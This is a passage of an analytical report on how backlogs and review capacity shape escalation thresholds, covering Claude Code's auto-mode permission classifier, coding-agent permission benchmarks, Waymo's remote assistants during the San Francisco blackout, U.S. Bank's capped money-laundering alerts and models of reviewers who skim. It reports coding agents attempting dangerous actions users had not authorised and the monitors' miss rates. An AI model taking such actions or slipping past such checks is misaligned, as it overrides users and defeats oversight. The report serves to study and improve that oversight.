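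| Harmless actions blocked (sample of 10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overstepping actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data-theft attempts missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 overstepping actions came from sessions in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The second stage checks only actions the filter has flagged, so it can release an action but can't block one that the filter let through. Adding this stage reduces needless blocks, but it may add misses and can't reduce them.

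Anthropic accepted the extra misses because it built auto mode for people who would otherwise turn the checks off. Users were approving 93% of manual prompts, and those who tired of clicking could switch to a setting that skips all permission prompts. A classifier that misses 17% of overstepping actions is a large improvement for those who switched. Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

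Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If 10 of every 10,000 actions that the classifier checks are dangerous, the second stage misses about one more of them and prevents about 810 needless blocks. It is then worth having if a miss does less harm than roughly 800 needless blocks. If 100 of the 10,000 are dangerous, the break-even point falls to about 80 needless blocks.

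A needless block does little harm, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. Even so, 800 retries are easier to justify for saving a customer database than for saving a scratch file, so one operating point can't suit both. By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination.

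The 17% is also uncertain because it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

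The software hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so how often people have to step in depends partly on these limits and the rate of needless blocks. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 235 checked actions with the filter alone, or about 5,000 with both stages. Anthropic presents the limits as a safeguard against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user would not want, but gives no reason for choosing three and twenty. The twenty-block limit is stricter for long sessions because they accumulate more needless blocks, even when the agent behaves no worse.

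The limits were the same in August 2026, when auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at its customer Gusto included at least one block, so an even smaller share must have reached either limit. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

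Users had already been cutting their own escalation rates. In June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips the checks. A designer who requires more approvals than users will tolerate may therefore get less review than one who requires fewer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the options. Manual mode requires approval for almost everything except reading files, another mode also allows file edits without approval, and the most permissive runs nearly everything without approval. Enterprise sessions still start in manual mode, and administrators can remove auto mode.

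### When the instructions leave out the limits

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of overstepping actions on AmPermBench, a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. They say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the two workloads differ.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on a later version of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. The three automatic checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed, and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones. None of them blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones, so a different threshold would have helped little.

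The main problem was that the users' requests left out rules. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything else the agent had read. One request, for example, asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that it could delete only the user's own. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the permitted scope and submitted the same actions again.

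| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. Stronger checking models did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from ten out of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to answer in the reasoning stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

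Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the benchmark's own answer key, so ordinary users would probably state the limits less exactly and gain less. The sentences helped the agents as well as the checkers. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Before adjusting any threshold, a refund company could write down which refunds the agent may grant, up to what amount and how long after purchase. Some requests may now receive high risk scores only because nobody has told the agent the policy.

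### Waymo's 70 remote assistants

Waymo's cars drive themselves and send requests to remote assistants when they need advice. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week.

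Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which is less than 1.8 minutes per ride, or about 11 seconds per mile. They therefore can't be driving the cars remotely for more than a small part of each trip. The number of requests depends on how long each one takes and how busy the assistants are, so the next table assumes values for both.

| Average time per request | Requests per ride if assistants are always busy | Requests per ride if they are busy half the time |
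|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 minutes | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 minutes | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The ratio is compatible with anything from several requests per ride to one every eleven rides. A team that has to answer quickly needs a lot of idle time, so for any given handling time the right-hand column is probably more accurate. Narrowing the range further would require data that the companies have not shared. Axios's *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo and six other companies did not give it to a US senator who asked about their remote assistance.

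Requests can also outnumber human answers. Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve most requests themselves before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*. A car may send a request early, as a precaution, and resolve the situation itself a moment later. But the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, and those cases may take much longer than ordinary requests and leave less time for them.

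The ratio is good evidence that the cars rarely occupy a person's time. Human Progress, a website that publishes commentary on technology, takes it as proof that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without human input. But it is no evidence that the cars request help whenever they should, because a car that made mistakes without detecting them would also need few assistants. The ratio describes ordinary days, not surges in requests like the one during the San Francisco power cut.

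Waymo's fleet has since grown, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. To keep one assistant for every 43 vehicles, Waymo would need 93 to 105 assistants on duty. If it still had 70, each car would have to use a quarter to a third less of their time to keep them no busier than before. Waymo could achieve that through better driving software, quicker answers, or a higher threshold for requesting help, but no one could tell which from the staffing ratio alone.

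A regulator can set the ratio instead. According to Human Progress, Chinese rules long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, although they have since loosened. That ratio provides about fourteen times as many operators per car as Waymo's, but it doesn't determine when a car must request an operator's help.

### U.S. Bank's capped alerts

US banks must watch for transactions that may involve money laundering. Software raises an alert when a transaction matches a suspicious pattern. An investigator then looks into it, and the bank files a suspicious activity report with the government if the transaction still seems suspicious. Each alert is an escalation, and the software's cut-off determines how many there are.

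U.S. Bank limited its alerts according to the size of its staff. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a decision by the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, the bank set its software to produce a certain number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until July 2014. The software ran 22 searches for suspicious patterns, and the bank capped the six that generated the most alerts. For much of that time it had between 25 and 30 investigators, and in 2012 it had over $340 billion in assets. In internal notes, one employee wrote that the number of alerts was increasingly based "solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk.

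From 2007, the bank had a good check on its cut-off, because investigators regularly reviewed a sample of cases just below the alert limits. In November 2011, its staff found that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives a range from more than 25% to as much as 80%.

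Chow's rule sets the threshold at the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. By that rule, a bank that stops at 50% is making an extreme choice, because it is acting as if an unreported suspicious transaction cost no more than two investigations. By comparison, the refund team's threshold is 0.06, so requests just below the cut-off have about a 6% chance of error.

Employees asked the bank to lower its thresholds and investigate more cases, but in April 2012 it stopped the testing. Its anti-money-laundering officer had warned in December 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and had projected a 47% rise in alerts, but the bank did not substantially increase the number of investigators except by acquiring other banks. Its regulator repeatedly warned against basing the amount of monitoring on staff size, and bank officials hid the caps from the regulator.

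Besides the caps, the bank kept work from investigators by having its software suppress new alerts from an account for 90 days after an earlier one, however suspicious the activity. A limited review of three searches in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive. FinCEN says that in another review, of wire transfers, more than 57,000 customers (possibly including some duplicates) had triggered alerts, and the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them. An escalation rate calculated from alerts would have looked high in that case, even though the bank's staff read almost none of the alerts.

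When the bank later reanalysed six months of activity, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 more reports, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. About 9% of the additional alerts led to a report, far fewer than in the earlier samples. This is consistent with diminishing returns, since the samples came from just below the limits and the reanalysis went further down, though it may also have covered other gaps in monitoring. Thirty investigators would each have had to handle about 134 more alerts per month, or six every working day. Lowering the thresholds that far would have required more staff, and the bank's own test results were a strong reason to hire them.

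The bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank owed FinCEN another $70 million. The settlements also covered other violations. FinCEN's director objected that the bank had capped alerts instead of increasing capacity. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000.

With only 30 investigators, the bank had to limit how many cases it escalated each day. But it erred in keeping the team almost the same size for years while its own tests showed how much it was missing. A deployer can reasonably set its current threshold to fit the size of its team, but it should consider the error rate just below that threshold when planning the next year's staffing.

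### A simulated team with a queue for escalations

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, October 2026) reverses U.S. Bank's approach. It simulates software teams of developers and AI agents, takes the escalation rate as given, and searches for the numbers of developers and agents that deliver the required features at the lowest cost.

In the simulation, an agent has a 1% to 3% chance of having to escalate to a developer each time it finishes a feature, bug fix or design proposal, with the lowest rate for the most capable agents. Escalations wait in a separate queue from design proposals that need approval. Each takes a junior developer four hours, a mid-level developer two and a senior developer one. Every week, developers first handle communication, agent monitoring and design reviews. They then work through the escalations and write code in the remaining time.

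At a typical project's pace of 12 features a week, a 2% escalation rate and two hours per escalation create about half an hour of work a week. At 1,000 features a week, the same settings produce 20 escalations, enough to occupy one full-time developer. With the least capable agents and junior developers, feature escalations would occupy three full-time developers. Bug fixes and design proposals would add more escalations.

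The simulation also includes a feedback loop. As unanswered escalations pile up, agents work more slowly, introduce more bugs and escalate more often. The effect peaks when the queue holds as much work as the whole team could do in a week. In the most severe setting, agents then work at 60% of their normal speed and raise 40% more escalations per item. A team with enough agents to keep delivering 1,000 features a week would have 56 hours of escalations to handle instead of 40.

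The assumed escalation rate is weakly supported. Herbold took it from *SWE-chat* (2026), which measured the share of turns in real coding sessions in which an agent stopped to ask for clarification, but the simulation applies that share to whole pieces of work. If a feature took five turns, each with an independent 2% chance of a stop, nearly 10% of features would involve at least one. But answering a clarifying question may take a minute rather than two hours. Herbold acknowledges that no estimates exist of how long developers need to resolve an escalation, so the simulated workload could be too high or too low.

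The best team with agents was cheaper than a human-only team in 71.6% of the scenarios where a human-only team could keep up. The figure was 98.8% with the most capable agents and 55.6% with the least capable ones at ordinary prices. Bugs that reached users were the largest cost, and the best teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. In the model, more capable agents also introduced fewer bugs, so these results do not show how much of the saving came from fewer escalations.

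The simulation results also don't show which escalation rate is best, because the simulated agents have no threshold to adjust. They escalate when they cannot finish a piece of work, never because they have finished it but might be wrong. To choose a threshold with this model, a team would have to add an estimate of how many bugs each additional escalation prevents.

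## How do backlogs and delays push systems toward more autonomy?

Once cases start to queue, a company comes under pressure to raise the escalation threshold that suited it at launch. Hiring reviewers takes weeks and improving a model can take months, but raising the threshold slows the queue's growth the same day. Sometimes the deployer does raise it, and sometimes users tire of waiting and switch off the approval prompts. Reviewers can also start checking cases less carefully, a change that doesn't appear in the system's settings.

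### Waymo and the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car first makes a blocking escalation, in which it asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross and by default waits until someone answers.

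Waymo (2026) described the day's events in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic lights went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park the cars or bring them in.

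Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that someone would have to examine each stop to tell whether the car needed help. The count therefore overstates how many long stops were due to slow answers.

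The city's emergency services called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. City officials said people also had to move more than 60 cars by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

The requests probably overwhelmed the assistants by arriving close together. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first account of the blackout, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If each crossing had taken an assistant one minute, the work would have kept about 11 people busy from noon to 11 pm, and Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty two months later. But if all 829 cars had asked for help at once, 70 assistants would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them, even with no requests from other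 cities.

Cars stuck in a group are also harder to help. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law. Assistants may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

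### Did Waymo lower its standard?

Three days after the blackout, Waymo announced that it would change when its cars ask for help. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and was now adapting them to its current scale. Cars would receive information about power cuts and cross dark junctions "more decisively". By the end of January, the company could mark a whole region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests, and had set up an alert for sudden surges.

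According to Wang, a Waymo director said at a city hearing in March that the company's cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights during a region-wide outage. In response to the same events, Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, instead called on Waymo to expand its staff and bring in many more people in an emergency.

There is a good case for Waymo's change. A single dark light might be a broken signal or an error in the car's perception, but during a known blackout the cause is almost certainly the power cut. Telling the car about the blackout therefore makes it less likely to be wrong, so it can escalate less often without any change in the threshold. Waiting was also dangerous, since stationary cars can block fire engines. Finally, if none of the 7,000 crossings ended in a collision, the true collision rate is probably below about 1 in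 2,300 crossings.

However, most of those 7,000 crossings may be little help in judging the change, which affects the junctions where a car would previously have asked a person. At the others, the car was confident and crossed without asking. Suppose the cars asked at 500 junctions. Even if none of those crossings led to a collision, that would only make a collision rate above 0.6% unlikely, and the record would partly reflect the assistants' judgment, since the cars crossed only after a person had confirmed.

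Waymo could settle much of this with its logs, which should show how often an assistant told a car to wait when it would otherwise have crossed. If that happened once in 1,000 requests, the confirmations added little except delay, but if it happened once in 20, the cars needed them. Assistants rushing to clear a backlog may have said yes too readily, so Waymo would need to look at quiet days as well. It could then compare how often cars braked suddenly or took another driver's turn at dark junctions before and after the update. Neither the filing nor Waymo's first account includes these figures.

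A later recall shows one way crossing decisively could go wrong. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 because they might not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers often direct traffic by hand during power cuts, and police did so in the December blackout. A car that knows about the blackout could still misjudge a junction where an officer is holding traffic back.

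The recall isn't evidence that the December update lowered safety, though, because Waymo had reported a similar fault ten days before the blackout. Its filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

### Users who switch the prompts off

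When a coding agent stops for approval, the person who has to answer is usually also waiting for the work, and can end the delay by changing a setting. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that skips every prompt. Anthropic also offers Claude Code users a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage, but they have to configure it for each new capability, so skipping the prompts is easier.

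Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users' habits differ with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

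Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The company also found that between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful supervision than it looks, because only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these shares are the same for all users, corrective interruptions rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. An interruption may also come too late,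 after the agent has acted.

The comparison by experience also does not show how much any one person changed, because heavy users may have preferred fewer prompts from the start. The study covered only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

Users can also remove prompts less visibly, by writing rules that grant standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such rules, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of the rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent writes, so nearly half of these users had in effect given the agent permission to do almost anything.

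Auto mode became Claude Code's default in August, except for people who had already chosen a different default. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

The change reduced human review for people who had been approving commands one by one, but it added a check for many others. Auto mode suspends any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, so the classifier checks those commands. The permission returns when the user leaves auto mode.

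How much safety users lose by switching off prompts depends on how well they were reading them. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If ordinary users do no better and dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, reducing prompts from 80% of sessions to 60% means users catch about 8 of every 100 dangerous commands instead of about 11.

### Reviewers who check less

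A review team can give the system more autonomy without anyone changing a setting. Suppose the refund agent escalates 10% of requests, but reviewers who are behind approve the 12 least risky cases each hour after only a glance. The company's records still show 60 reviews an hour and an escalation rate of 10%, but people are really checking only 8% of requests. The number of errors that go out without a real review rises from 5.7 to 7.1 an hour.

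Such skimming can be rational. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the risk π that it contains an error, and chooses the number of hours *r* to spend checking it that gives the lowest total cost:

θ × *r* + *K* × π × e^(−κ*r*).

As before, θ is the cost to the queue of an hour of the reviewer's time, *K* the cost of an error that escapes, and κ the rate at which checking removes errors. At the start of a check, each hour saves κ × *K* × π and costs θ, so checking is worthwhile only when

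π > θ / (κ × *K*).

The minimum risk level at which a draft is worth checking equals the cost of reviewer time divided by the product of review effectiveness and error cost. Like the escalation threshold, this minimum rises when reviewers are busy. Reviewers pass drafts below it without checking them.

In their example of a riskier mix of drafts, κ and *K* are both 2 and the number of drafts arriving per hour stays constant. The cost of reviewer time rises from 0.426 to 1.316, and the level worth checking rises in proportion. The table gives both levels and other figures calculated from the model's formulas and settings.

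| | Ordinary mix | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error before review | 40% | 69% |
| Risk level worth checking | 0.106 | 0.329 |
| Drafts that nobody checks | 25% | 10% |
| Average checking time per draft | 32 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Drafts with an error after review | 9% | 32% |
| Average repair time per draft | 8 minutes | 28 minutes |

Reviewers open a larger share of the riskier drafts because so many are clearly risky, but they spend a third less time on each draft, so their checks are less thorough when there are more errors to find. If the level had stayed at 0.106, fewer than 2% of the riskier drafts would have gone unchecked.

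Reviewer time becomes three times as costly when drafts are riskier, for two reasons of about equal weight. In this model, its cost is proportional to the average squared time a draft takes, divided by the square of the team's spare capacity. Riskier drafts more often need long repairs, which raises the average squared time by 78%. They also take longer on average, which cuts spare capacity from 50% to 38% and raises the cost by another 74%.

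Errors that reviewers miss create repair work, which lengthens the queue and makes it even harder to spare time for checking. The same team with the same drafts can therefore settle into more than one pattern. Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested pattern and note that the others involve longer queues and less checking. A team that fell into a more congested pattern during a bad week might stay in it after the drafts returned to normal, although their model does not cover how teams move between patterns.

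The example probably overstates how far a rational reviewer should cut back, because it keeps the cost of an escaped error at 2 in both cases. Repairing an escaped error takes an average of 1.5 hours. In the model, that time costs 0.64 with the ordinary mix and 1.97 with the riskier one, so in the riskier case almost nothing is left for the harm to customers. If the harm stayed the same and the repair cost rose with congestion, an escaped error would cost about 3.3. At the same cost of reviewer time, the level worth checking would then be 0.20 instead of 0.33. Reviewers who ignore the later work of repairing missed errors will check too little even by their own team's interests.

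People can also abuse predictable gaps in checking. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that people who learn which cases get little scrutiny can aim just below the level that triggers closer scrutiny, and they suggest inspecting some low-risk cases at random. A customer who noticed that small refund claims always go through on busy afternoons could submit them at those times.

### Adjustment or erosion?

All of these shifts can be defended. As Wang and Rachev showed, the best threshold rises with the backlog. A check that rarely changes the outcome takes up reviewers' time and adds little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so requiring less human approval could improve safety. Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, which leaves room to correct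 most mistakes afterwards.

The opposing argument is that a backlog and the relief from raising the threshold are both visible within minutes, while the additional errors may surface weeks later or never, because nobody reviewed those cases. A manager who responds to what is visible will therefore raise the threshold more readily than lower it. When errors are just as visible, the pressure can reverse. Rivers reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after cars repeatedly entered construction zones, and that the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

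Comparisons with current practice can also lower a standard gradually. Anthropic tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a reasonable test for deciding what to offer those users next, but they were clicking through partly because there were so many prompts, and their inattention then became a reason to remove the prompts. The test did not compare auto mode with a well-rested person who sees five important questions a day. Each change can improve on the one before and still leave less protection than the original design was meant to provide.

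A deployer can tell adjustment from erosion by asking whether it would make the same change if its reviewers had time to spare. If it would, the change is a recalibration, which must rest on evidence that the cases are safer than they seemed or that review adds little. If the backlog is the only reason, the change is load shedding. That can also be sensible if someone has estimated and accepted the additional errors, and if the threshold comes back down when the queue clears. A change made because of a backlog that meets neither condition is erosion.

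Suppose the refund company's agent goes from escalating 10% of requests to 8% during a surge, and nobody changes it back. Reviewers then get 12 fewer cases an hour than they could comfortably handle, and about 1.4 more errors an hour go out, or about 58 over a 40-hour week. At €200 each, those errors cost about €11,500, while reviewing the cases would have cost about €1,440 in staff time.

Waymo's update partly passes this test. Information about a blackout helps explain a dark traffic light, which would justify fewer requests even if assistants were idle. The new rule also applies only while a region is marked as blacked out. But Waymo also cited its current scale, which is an argument about workload. Without the assistants' answers, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change the evidence supports.

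The default in Claude Code has better support than the extension to other apps, because Anthropic measured how many dangerous commands the classifier misses and published the result. Anthropic says the safety data it published in August is specifically for Claude Code, where a user can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file. Mistakes by an agent that sends emails or edits shared documents may be harder to reverse.

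Users who grant standing permissions to save time usually haven't estimated the risk. A developer might approve every Python command to get through a busy afternoon, and that permission remains until someone deletes it. Software could make such permissions expire at the end of a session, so that many of them would reduce the review load only temporarily.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues for treating autonomy as a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of more capable models. Autonomy that grows because reviewers check less carefully is the furthest from this, because nobody decides on it. A manager who finds reviewers skimming 60 cases an hour could openly raise the threshold so that the agent escalates 48. Reviewers could then spend up to seven and a half minutes on each case, and the company's records would show how many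 requests people actually check.

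## What should give way when the review queue is full?

A manager who raises the threshold to shorten the queue accepts that more errors will go unreviewed. The company could instead let cases wait, refuse them, slow or pause the agent, hire reviewers, or shorten each review.

### What each option costs

Suppose the refund company has promised that at most 0.5% of the agent's unreviewed decisions will be wrong. To keep that promise at 600 requests an hour, the agent has to escalate 120 of them. Six reviewers can finish only 72 an hour, which leaves 48 with nobody to review them.

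| Option | What it takes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Escalate 10% and accept an error rate of about 1.05% | About 3.3 more unreviewed errors an hour |
| Let cases wait | Nothing at first | The backlog grows by 48 cases an hour |
| Refuse by default | Refuse 48 requests an hour unread | Customers with valid claims go unpaid |
| Slow or pause the agent | Accept fewer than 360 requests an hour | More than 240 customers an hour must wait or give up |
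| Add reviewers | Employ at least eleven | About €180 an hour in extra wages |
| Shorten reviews | Finish each one in under three minutes | Reviewers probably miss more errors |

Hiring costs less than accepting 1.05% if each error costs more than about €55. If errors cost less than that, keeping the promise costs more than the errors would, though the company may have other reasons to keep it. Hiring also takes weeks, so the company needs another option in the meantime.

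Letting cases wait works for a short surge. After eight hours at this rate, the backlog would be about 384 cases, and a new case would wait more than five hours. If an hour's delay costs €10 per case, each further hour would cost over €3,800.

Cutting intake delays many customers who never needed a reviewer. The agent could have settled on its own 192 of every 240 requests the company turns away. Since the agent can score a request almost instantly, the company would do better to score everything and hold back only the 48 risky cases it can't review. Slowing the whole system makes more sense for a coding agent, whose risky actions appear only after it has started a task.

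Shorter reviews would technically let the company keep its promise, because the 0.5% limit covers only decisions that nobody reviewed. If the company escalates 10% of decisions and reviewers catch 90% of the errors in them, about 7.25 errors an hour get through, including those in unreviewed decisions. If it escalated 20% and hurried reviewers caught fewer than about 75%, more errors would get through. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a proposal for limiting the work that reaches human reviewers, cites evidence of this risk from a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

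### Should the backlog move the threshold?

Wang and Rachev argue that quality standards should depend on available capacity, so their threshold rises with the shadow price of reviewers' time. As it rises, the least risky of the cases the agent would otherwise escalate go unreviewed.

Limiting errors doesn't protect people from the harm caused by delay. When a fraud system wrongly freezes someone's bank account, every hour of waiting for review hurts them, even if the reviewer makes the right decision. During the San Francisco blackout, robotaxis waiting for a human to answer added to the traffic jams. A threshold that ignores the queue can therefore keep the error rate low while making customers worse off.

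The case for a fixed threshold is that a flexible one gives the least protection when something has gone wrong. A faulty update or an attack can cause a surge in escalations. If the threshold rises with the backlog, reviewers then see a smaller share of the agent's decisions just as those decisions become less trustworthy. Someone who wants a bad claim paid could also submit many doubtful ones to lengthen the queue. With a fixed threshold, a shortage of reviewers causes delays or refused work, which managers can't easily overlook.

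Overload can also hide its own effects. As Naito points out, an institution responds only to the errors it detects. Suppose an office receives 100 filings a week, ten of them contain an error, and reviewers catch nine. If filings and errors both double and the catch rate falls to 45%, the office still records nine errors a week, but eleven get through instead of one.

Which argument is stronger depends on the case. For a small refund with a 5% chance of error, a long wait may well do more harm than the occasional mistake. Delay is usually easier to accept when an action could cause serious or permanent damage. Since one queue often contains both kinds of case, a company has good reason to let the threshold move for the first kind but not the second.

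### A flexible band under a fixed ceiling

Wang and Rachev's model includes a maximum permissible escalation threshold. The threshold can rise and fall with the backlog up to that maximum, but cases above the maximum always go to a person, however long the backlog is.

With six reviewers, the refund company has no room for a flexible band under its 0.5% limit, because the 120 compulsory reviews per hour exceed its capacity of 72. A limit of 1.3% would put a ceiling of 0.20 on the threshold and make review compulsory for only the riskiest 8% of requests. Those requests would take up 48 reviews per hour, leaving 24 for others.

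On a quiet morning, the agent could escalate up to 20% of requests. As the backlog grew, the threshold would rise until the agent escalated only the compulsory 8%. At a backlog of 60, the agent would escalate 4% if it followed the company's shadow prices alone, but the ceiling on the threshold would keep the rate at 8%. Even at 8%, reviewers would finish 24 more cases an hour than arrived.

Keeping the ceiling in force when the queue is full costs the company up to €11 per case. With a backlog of 60, a request with a 20% chance of error has an expected error cost of €40, but reviewing it costs about €51 once the delay to other customers is included.

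If demand rose above 900 requests an hour, compulsory cases alone would exceed the team's capacity. The company would then have to hold back risky requests, let them wait or find more reviewers.

The 0.20 ceiling also has to change when the agent becomes less reliable, so that the unreviewed error rate stays within the fixed limit the company will tolerate. If the chance of error doubled on every request, escalating 8% of requests would leave an unreviewed error rate of about 2.6%. To stay within 1.3%, the agent would have to escalate about 17%, and six reviewers could keep up only if the company accepted fewer than about 420 requests an hour.

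A ceiling offers little protection if the manager of a busy queue can change it alone. Besanson recommends giving each threshold an owner, an approval record, a start date and a history of changes, and having legal, compliance and engineering staff all sign off. The refund company could let software move the threshold within the band but require all three groups to approve any change to the tolerated error rate.

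### Limits on reviewers' workload

A company can also cap its reviewers' workload. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommends this in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which it wrote for the Australian government in August 2026. Once the workload exceeds the cap, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

These remedies do not include raising the threshold or shortening reviews. However long the queue is, the framework lets software handle low-risk, reversible actions and sends high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or low-confidence ones to people. Besides letting reviewers approve or reject actions, it gives them the authority to pause a workflow, revoke an agent's access to tools and undo actions.

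Pausing low-priority agents is useful when several agents share a review team. If the refund reviewers also approved 12 discount offers an hour from a sales agent, pausing that agent would free one reviewer with little harm to customers. That reviewer could cover only a quarter of the refund team's shortfall of 48 cases an hour. The framework doesn't include a recommended maximum load.

Naito's design, also from August 2026, is for institutions where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. AI makes submissions easy to produce, but people still have to review them. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

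The design caps the total time that reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week, and requires each review to meet a set standard. Reviewers carry unfinished work over to the next week instead of rushing it. If *Q* is the backlog, *A* the newly admitted work and *K* the cap, all in hours of review, then

next week's backlog = max(0, *Q* + *A* − *K*).

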